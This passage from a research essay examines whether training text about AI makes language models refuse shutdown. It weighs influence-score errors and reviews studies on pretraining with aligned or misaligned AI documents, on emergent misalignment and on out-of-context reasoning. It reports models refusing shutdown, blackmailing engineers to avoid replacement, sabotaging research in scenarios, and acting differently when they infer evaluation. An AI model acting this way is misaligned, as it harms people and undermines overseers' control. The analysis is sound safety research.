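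|---|---|---|
| Extreme scores | At 810 million parameters, six irrelevant passages score 4.1 to 9.9 on one math query | The scores are mostly error |
| Improbable answers | Every model scores the same fixed answers | Surprising words dominate the small model's scores |
| Network width | The straight-line error falls with width in a small digit classifier | It also falls with size in language models |
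| Damping | One rule sets the constant at every size | The rule affects small and large models differently |
| Training runs | The study has one model per size | Another run could give a noticeably different list |

The extreme scores come from the problem about a babysitter's wages. Between the smallest model and the next one up, the top score falls by a factor of about 22, and the other five fall by factors of about 10 to 14. The top scores on all seven queries that the hired readers covered suggest a wider pattern. The numbers in brackets are the earlier rough counts of related passages among the top six.

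| Query | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 0.366 (5) | 0.454 (2) | 0.061 (5) |
| Mount Doom | 0.409 (6) | 0.715 (4) | 0.119 (6) |
| Inflation | 0.190 (5) | 0.195 (4) | 0.055 (6) |
| First president | 0.107 (5) | 0.061 (0) | 0.014 (3) |
| Babysitter's wages | 9.924 (0) | 0.456 (5) | 0.375 (4) |
| Binary search | 0.277 (1) | 0.066 (3) | 0.027 (6) |
| Trade | 0.790 (1) | 0.637 (1) | 0.126 (3) |

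On six of the seven queries, counting one tie, the model with the highest top score has the fewest related passages. This is the expected pattern if errors raised some scores and pushed irrelevant text to the top. Such errors would also help explain why the 6.4-billion-parameter model did so badly on the bullet and Mount Doom queries, which a steady growth in abstraction does not explain. But the counts are subjective, and the difference on the inflation query is too small to mean much.

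Improbable answers could affect the lists of influential passages, because the straight-line estimate exaggerates a passage's effect most when the model assigns the answer a low probability. For a token with probability $p$, the log probability rises at a rate of $1 - p$ as the model's raw score for that token increases. If $p$ is 1 percent and a passage would raise the raw score by 10, the straight-line estimate is a gain of 9.9, but the log probability can rise by only 4.6 before the probability reaches 100 percent.

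The same rate also determines how much each word in the answer counts. A token with a probability of 1 percent has a slope of 0.99, while one with a probability of 90 percent has a slope of 0.1. If the small model gives the verb "existing" a very low probability, passages that raise that probability will dominate its list. A large model may predict the word fairly well, so more of its score depends on choices that remain uncertain, such as whether to consent. The lists would then differ even if the scores were perfectly accurate. Scoring only the words "do not consent" with every model would be a simple way to test this.

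The damping rule sets $\lambda$ to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. In a layer with one direction of curvature 100 and another of curvature 1, $\lambda$ is about 5, and the formula weights the flatter direction 17 times as heavily as the other. With 99 directions of curvature 1 instead of one, $\lambda$ is about 0.2 and the factor is 84. If curvature is spread differently in large models than in small ones, the same rule corrects more or less strongly for features that many passages share. It isn't clear whether that would favor wording or theme, but rescoring with several values of $\lambda$ would show how much the scores depend on it.

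The variation between training runs is also unknown. The 2023 study used a single model per size, so its results can't separate the effect of size from random variation between runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the effect of data as a change in the distribution of outcomes across random training runs. It used unrolled differentiation to predict how that distribution shifts when researchers remove part of the data.

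Some likely errors work in the opposite direction. Only the largest model's scores relied on the extra block-diagonal approximation. If all four models trained on the full 850 billion tokens, the smallest had about 1,050 tokens per parameter and the largest only 16, so the largest was probably further from convergence. Both differences should make the largest model's list less reliable, but its passages are still more relevant.

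### Whether the contrast survives inaccurate scores

The accuracy of a passage's score is a separate question from whether the lists really differ with model size. A score could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing which kind of passage ranks first.

For the shutdown refusal, nine of the smallest model's ten passages contain the word "existing", and four of the largest model's ten have AI characters. Random errors would have filled the lists with unrelated text, so both lists must reflect something about the models. If stories about machines affected the small model at all, their effect was weaker than that of shared phrases, which is close to what the 2023 study claims. For the babysitter problem, however, the smallest model's list looks like noise, so its contrast with the largest model's worked calculations may reveal nothing about how the small model learned arithmetic.

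A systematic bias toward surprising words is harder to dismiss, because it could produce the phrase matches seen in the smallest model. The comparison of gradients for texts and their altered copies is some evidence that this bias is not the whole explanation. That comparison used no curvature matrix, damping or fixed answer, and larger models still depended less on wording than smaller ones.

A short training experiment could test the contrast without relying on the scores. Researchers would train the smallest and largest models for a few steps on each other's top passages, with random passages as a control, and measure how the probability of the refusal changed. If the contrast is real, the scene with Hal should raise that probability in the large model but have little effect in the small one, where the passages about failing coalitions and stock market colleges should raise it more. If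 the scene with Hal raised the probability equally in both models, the 2023 lists would have exaggerated the difference between them.

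## Whether AI-related passages change how models behave

The conclusion that larger models more readily apply training text about AI to themselves depends on five claims, and the 2023 influence scores provide evidence on only some of them.

| Claim | What the 2023 scores contribute |
|---|---|
| Training on the top passages makes the refusal more probable | A direct estimate, of unknown accuracy at 52 billion parameters |
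| The passages have this effect because they concern AI | Indirect evidence from the subjects on the lists |
| The model treats the passages as being about itself | Nothing |
| This tendency grows with model size | A change in the lists, but no measure of the tendency |
| The tendency survives fine-tuning | Nothing, because the scores come from pretrained models |

A reader who is 80 percent sure of each claim, assuming the ones above it are true, should be only about 33 percent sure of all five. Since 2023, researchers have tested some of these claims more directly by changing the text about AI that models are given and measuring how the models then behave.

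### Machines and the wish to survive

Even if the stories make the refusal more probable, their subject may not be the reason. The scene with Hal has both a talking machine and a threat to survival, while the chatbot script has only the machine and the desert story has only the threat. All three are in the largest model's top ten, so a passage can score high without being about AI, or without being about survival.

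The refusal may therefore draw on a general theme of not wanting to end, with AI as just one setting, though the theme alone wouldn't explain why so many machines are on the list. Researchers could test this by scoring four versions of one scene, in which either a ship's computer or a sailor pleads to stay or just discusses the route. If the plea raised the score about equally for both speakers, the theme would be general. If it raised the score much more for the computer, the model would be drawing on something specific to machines that resist an ending.

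Finished assistants seem to draw on both text about people and text about AI. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" as if it were human. They also began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that fine-tuning encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar portrayals of AI. However, the unfinished sentence had already given the assistant a secret goal, so the example shows how the model portrays a scheming AI more than what it would do unprompted.

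### Describing itself or writing a character

A pretrained model that completes a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant" is predicting a document. It would continue the human's lines in the same way, and nothing in the format marks the assistant's lines as the model's own. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story completed by a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a man named David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. The model has to represent David's ambition to write this, but no reader would conclude that the model wants the job. The shutdown refusal could likewise be a line written for a character.

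The character might be human. According to Marks and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a character resembles an AI assistant. Before fine-tuning, the same direction exists but appears to represent helpful human characters. But the shutdown prompt makes a machine more likely, since people rarely ask other people for consent to shut them down.

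On the opposing view, the distinction between a character and the model matters little for safety. If a model that controls a company's email plays an AI that blackmails people, a real engineer still receives the threat. A model that plays the assistant the way stories portray AI is therefore doing what people worry about. Owain Evans, a co-author of "Taken out of context", has a similar view of how models act. In a podcast episode that Qureshi summarized in 2026, he guessed that most sophisticated agency in models works through such characters rather than through a hidden, entirely alien agent.

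On this view, the model only has to classify the assistant as an AI and give it the traits it has learned to associate with AIs. Self-application in the strict sense requires more, because the model must also identify itself with the AI in a story. Changing the character, for example by putting a new name in the prompt, should change the behavior if the traits belong to the character, but should matter much less if the model treats the stories as descriptions of the system producing the words.

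*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind from Anthropic. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as its training text led it to expect AIs to act. This fits the character view. But safety training had linked good conduct to the name Claude, so the test is better evidence of when that training works than of what caused the misbehavior.

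They also found that a model can distinguish between itself and the character it plays. After training on documents about Claude's values, a model gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed even in Claude Opus 4.5. If a model doesn't fully identify with the character its developers trained it to be, there is less reason to assume that a pretrained model identifies with Hal.

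### Training with more or less text about AI

The most direct evidence that text about AI changes behavior comes from "Alignment Pretraining". Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI and about sinister intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. These made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and were replaced with repeated text from the rest. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AIs making misaligned choices for one model and aligned choices for the other.

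The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an assistant designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios and none for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

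| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

These results don't depend on the accuracy of influence scores, because the researchers changed the training text and measured the models' behavior. The aligned examples worked nearly as well on questions without matching documents, so the model had not simply memorized answers. In the filtered model, misaligned choices fell by 14 and 18 percentage points, even though the filter targeted text about AI and should have left most stories about people struggling to survive. If the model had drawn only on the general theme of survival, removing text about AI should have made little difference. However, the questions cover deception, flattery and power seeking as well as avoiding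 shutdown, so the result may not hold for the shutdown refusal in particular.

There is more evidence that stories about good AI improve a model's behavior than that stories about bad AI worsen it. The researchers presented each pair of options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned option half the time. The model with added misaligned examples chose it 51 percent of the time, which could mean it had barely any preference. The added examples had no effect on the questions without matching documents.

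The study does not show whether a model applies the documents to itself or to a character. The prompts told the model that it was an AI assistant, and Tice and colleagues describe the questions as measuring how the model predicts an "AI assistant" persona will behave. None of the four models was trained on stories about people who act well under pressure, so the study also can't show how much of the benefit comes from the AI subject and how much from examples of good conduct in general.

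The researchers then fine-tuned all four models in the same way. When a prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the aligned examples persisted after fine-tuning, though the gaps between models generally narrowed. The model that had read misaligned examples now chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

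The timing of the added documents also matters, because influence scores concern text added at the end of training. In one variant, Tice and colleagues added aligned documents only during the last 1 percent of base-model training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After fine-tuning, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such documents throughout. Late additions can therefore change behavior substantially, and a good influence score should be able to predict this kind of change.

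In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

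On the multiple-choice questions from "Alignment Pretraining", the three copies scored in the expected order, with smaller differences than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on passages about good AI and the copy trained on passages about bad AI usually scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as by writing code, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

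A model trained on 230,000 documents describing misbehaving AIs showed more concern for people's well-being on one benchmark than a model trained on documents about good AIs, but the second model did better on a test in which it could blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The benchmark result is a problem for the simplest version of self-fulfilling misalignment, which predicts that a model will apply descriptions of misbehaving AIs to itself and behave worse. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of alignment more salient, which could help a model learn good conduct later. The documents may also have been too few, or too different from real use, for a larger effect to appear.

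### Anthropic's account of blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic described fictional scenarios in which models from several developers blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account of the research by Kutasov and colleagues. The reasons models gave also differed from those in the 2023 refusal. In one sample, a model argued that decommissioning would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal, much the same reason the coffee robot had for disabling its off switch.

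Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training on good behavior might have accidentally encouraged it, or it might have come from other parts of fine-tuning, such as capabilities training. Or safety training might not have covered situations in which the model acts as an agent, so the model reverted to expectations from pretraining. They concluded that the third explanation was largely correct.

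To test this, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail, but misconduct still fell significantly in the test scenarios. A larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's intended values reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefit of documents about Claude's values persisted through reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards good responses. This is further evidence that an effect of pretraining-style text can survive later training.

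Anthropic was more definite about the cause in a public statement. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical article says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

Training on good stories fixed the behavior, but that doesn't prove bad stories caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also nearly eliminated the misconduct with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advises people on ethical dilemmas. By the same reasoning, a shortage of ethical advice in the training data could be the cause. Removing the science fiction and retraining the model would provide stronger evidence. The filtered model in "Alignment Pretraining" comes closer to that test, but it was a much weaker model and only answered multiple-choice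 questions.

### From ranked documents to behavior

Nobody appears to have traced a refusal to stories about AI and then trained a model without those stories. Two studies from 2026 combine attribution with training to study a related problem, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations.

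*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used approximate influence functions to choose fine-tuning examples. Training on higher-scoring examples led to more misalignment than training on lower-scoring ones. Influence scores can therefore help predict a model's behavior as well as the probability of one fixed answer. The researchers could not explain what made the top examples influential. The scores correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence. Similarly, the Hal passage's first place in the 2023 lists does not establish that it was influential because Hal is a lonely machine.

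In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced behavior back to web text by a different method. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features that became stronger. Amplifying one of these features in the largest model, Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after the harmful fine-tuning.

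Next, the researchers ranked one million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of villains from fan websites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Their main themes were villainy and control rather than AI. Like the desert story, this suggests that an assistant's bad conduct can draw on text about people and invented characters who aren't machines. But the ranking doesn't establish that these documents created the features, because it shows only which documents activate them, and the researchers used a public stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

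Training on the documents themselves produced little coherent misalignment. The strongest result for Gemma 3 was 4.6 percent misaligned answers, with 32 percent of answers incoherent. The researchers then had another model write a question and answer based on each document. Training on 1,000 of these pairs produced 10.4 percent misaligned answers with far less incoherence. Pairs based on random documents produced 4.0 percent, so the content of the documents did affect misalignment, but only when it was presented as an assistant's reply.

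Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant role rather than create a new one. If so, a model can learn about a villain from its training text without behaving like one as the assistant. Unlike the web documents, the synthetic pairs also had a language model's phrasing, which could account for some of their effect. The documents in "Alignment Pretraining" were also synthetic, and they explicitly described AIs making choices. Either property, or their much larger number, could explain why they changed behavior when the human-written web pages did not.

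### Acting on descriptions at different sizes

The early experiments with fictitious chatbots are still among the few direct tests of whether model size affects how models act on descriptions of AI. Berglund and colleagues described seven chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin, without giving examples of their replies. When they trained GPT-3 on many copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, at most 6 percent of its replies were correct, compared with 2 percent without this training. With 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17 percent.

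When the training data also included examples from other chatbots, accuracy increased with size across four GPT-3 models and two from Meta's LLaMA series. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them. Part of this trend reflects general ability, because smaller models also did worse when the prompt contained the instructions. A model that can't write German can't answer as Pangolin would, even if it has understood the description. Accuracy was also low, at most 9 percent, when a model had to combine two documents, such as one naming Pangolin's maker and another describing its replies.

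Another of their experiments shows how fine-tuning could spread a described behavior beyond the character described. The researchers rewarded 7-billion-parameter models for positive film reviews and, much more heavily, for replies in German. The model already trained on descriptions of Pangolin, a chatbot that replies in German, soon answered in German 88 percent of the time. An otherwise similar model without those descriptions never learned to earn the larger reward. After fine-tuning, the first model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

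Later work came closer than the chatbot tests to testing whether a model applies descriptions to itself, because the training documents used the model's own name, which a story about Hal does not. According to Marks and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents that said Llama Nemotron adds type hints (labels that state what kind of data a piece of code handles) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added the hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

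Other researchers have studied the opposite direction, in which a model's trained behavior changes how it describes itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose risky options and found that the models could then describe themselves as risky. This ability could help a model recognize which descriptions fit it, but the experiment did not test whether the model adopts traits from stories.

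The effect of AI stories could grow or shrink as models become more capable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's (2025) concern that the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, which training text portrays more negatively. Tice and colleagues cite evidence from Ji and colleagues (2025) that the pull of pretraining increases with model size. But a more capable model may also be better at judging which descriptions to believe. When Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news outlets, GPT-3 learned to repeat those from the more reliable one. This experiment tested only recall, at a single model size, but a model might similarly learn that science fiction is a poor guide to how real assistants behave.

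"Alignment Pretraining" can't settle the matter because its main models were all the same size. Let $m(n)$ be the percentage of misaligned choices by a model with $n$ parameters. The effect of ordinary text about AI is then

$$D(n) = m_{\text{with AI text}}(n) - m_{\text{without AI text}}(n).$$

For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, on the questions with matching documents, $D$ is 45 − 31 = 14 percentage points. The claim about size requires $D$ to rise with $n$, which a single value can't show. The OpenAI experiment can't supply a second value because it used different amounts of text and different later training, and had no model with the AI text removed.

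A proper comparison would train models of several sizes with and without the same AI text, then fine-tune them all in the same way. It would also train models on stories about people instead, to show whether any growth in the effect with model size is specific to text about AI. A small model that can't follow the questions would answer at random and have a $D$ of zero for that reason alone, so the questions would have to be simple enough for every model to follow.
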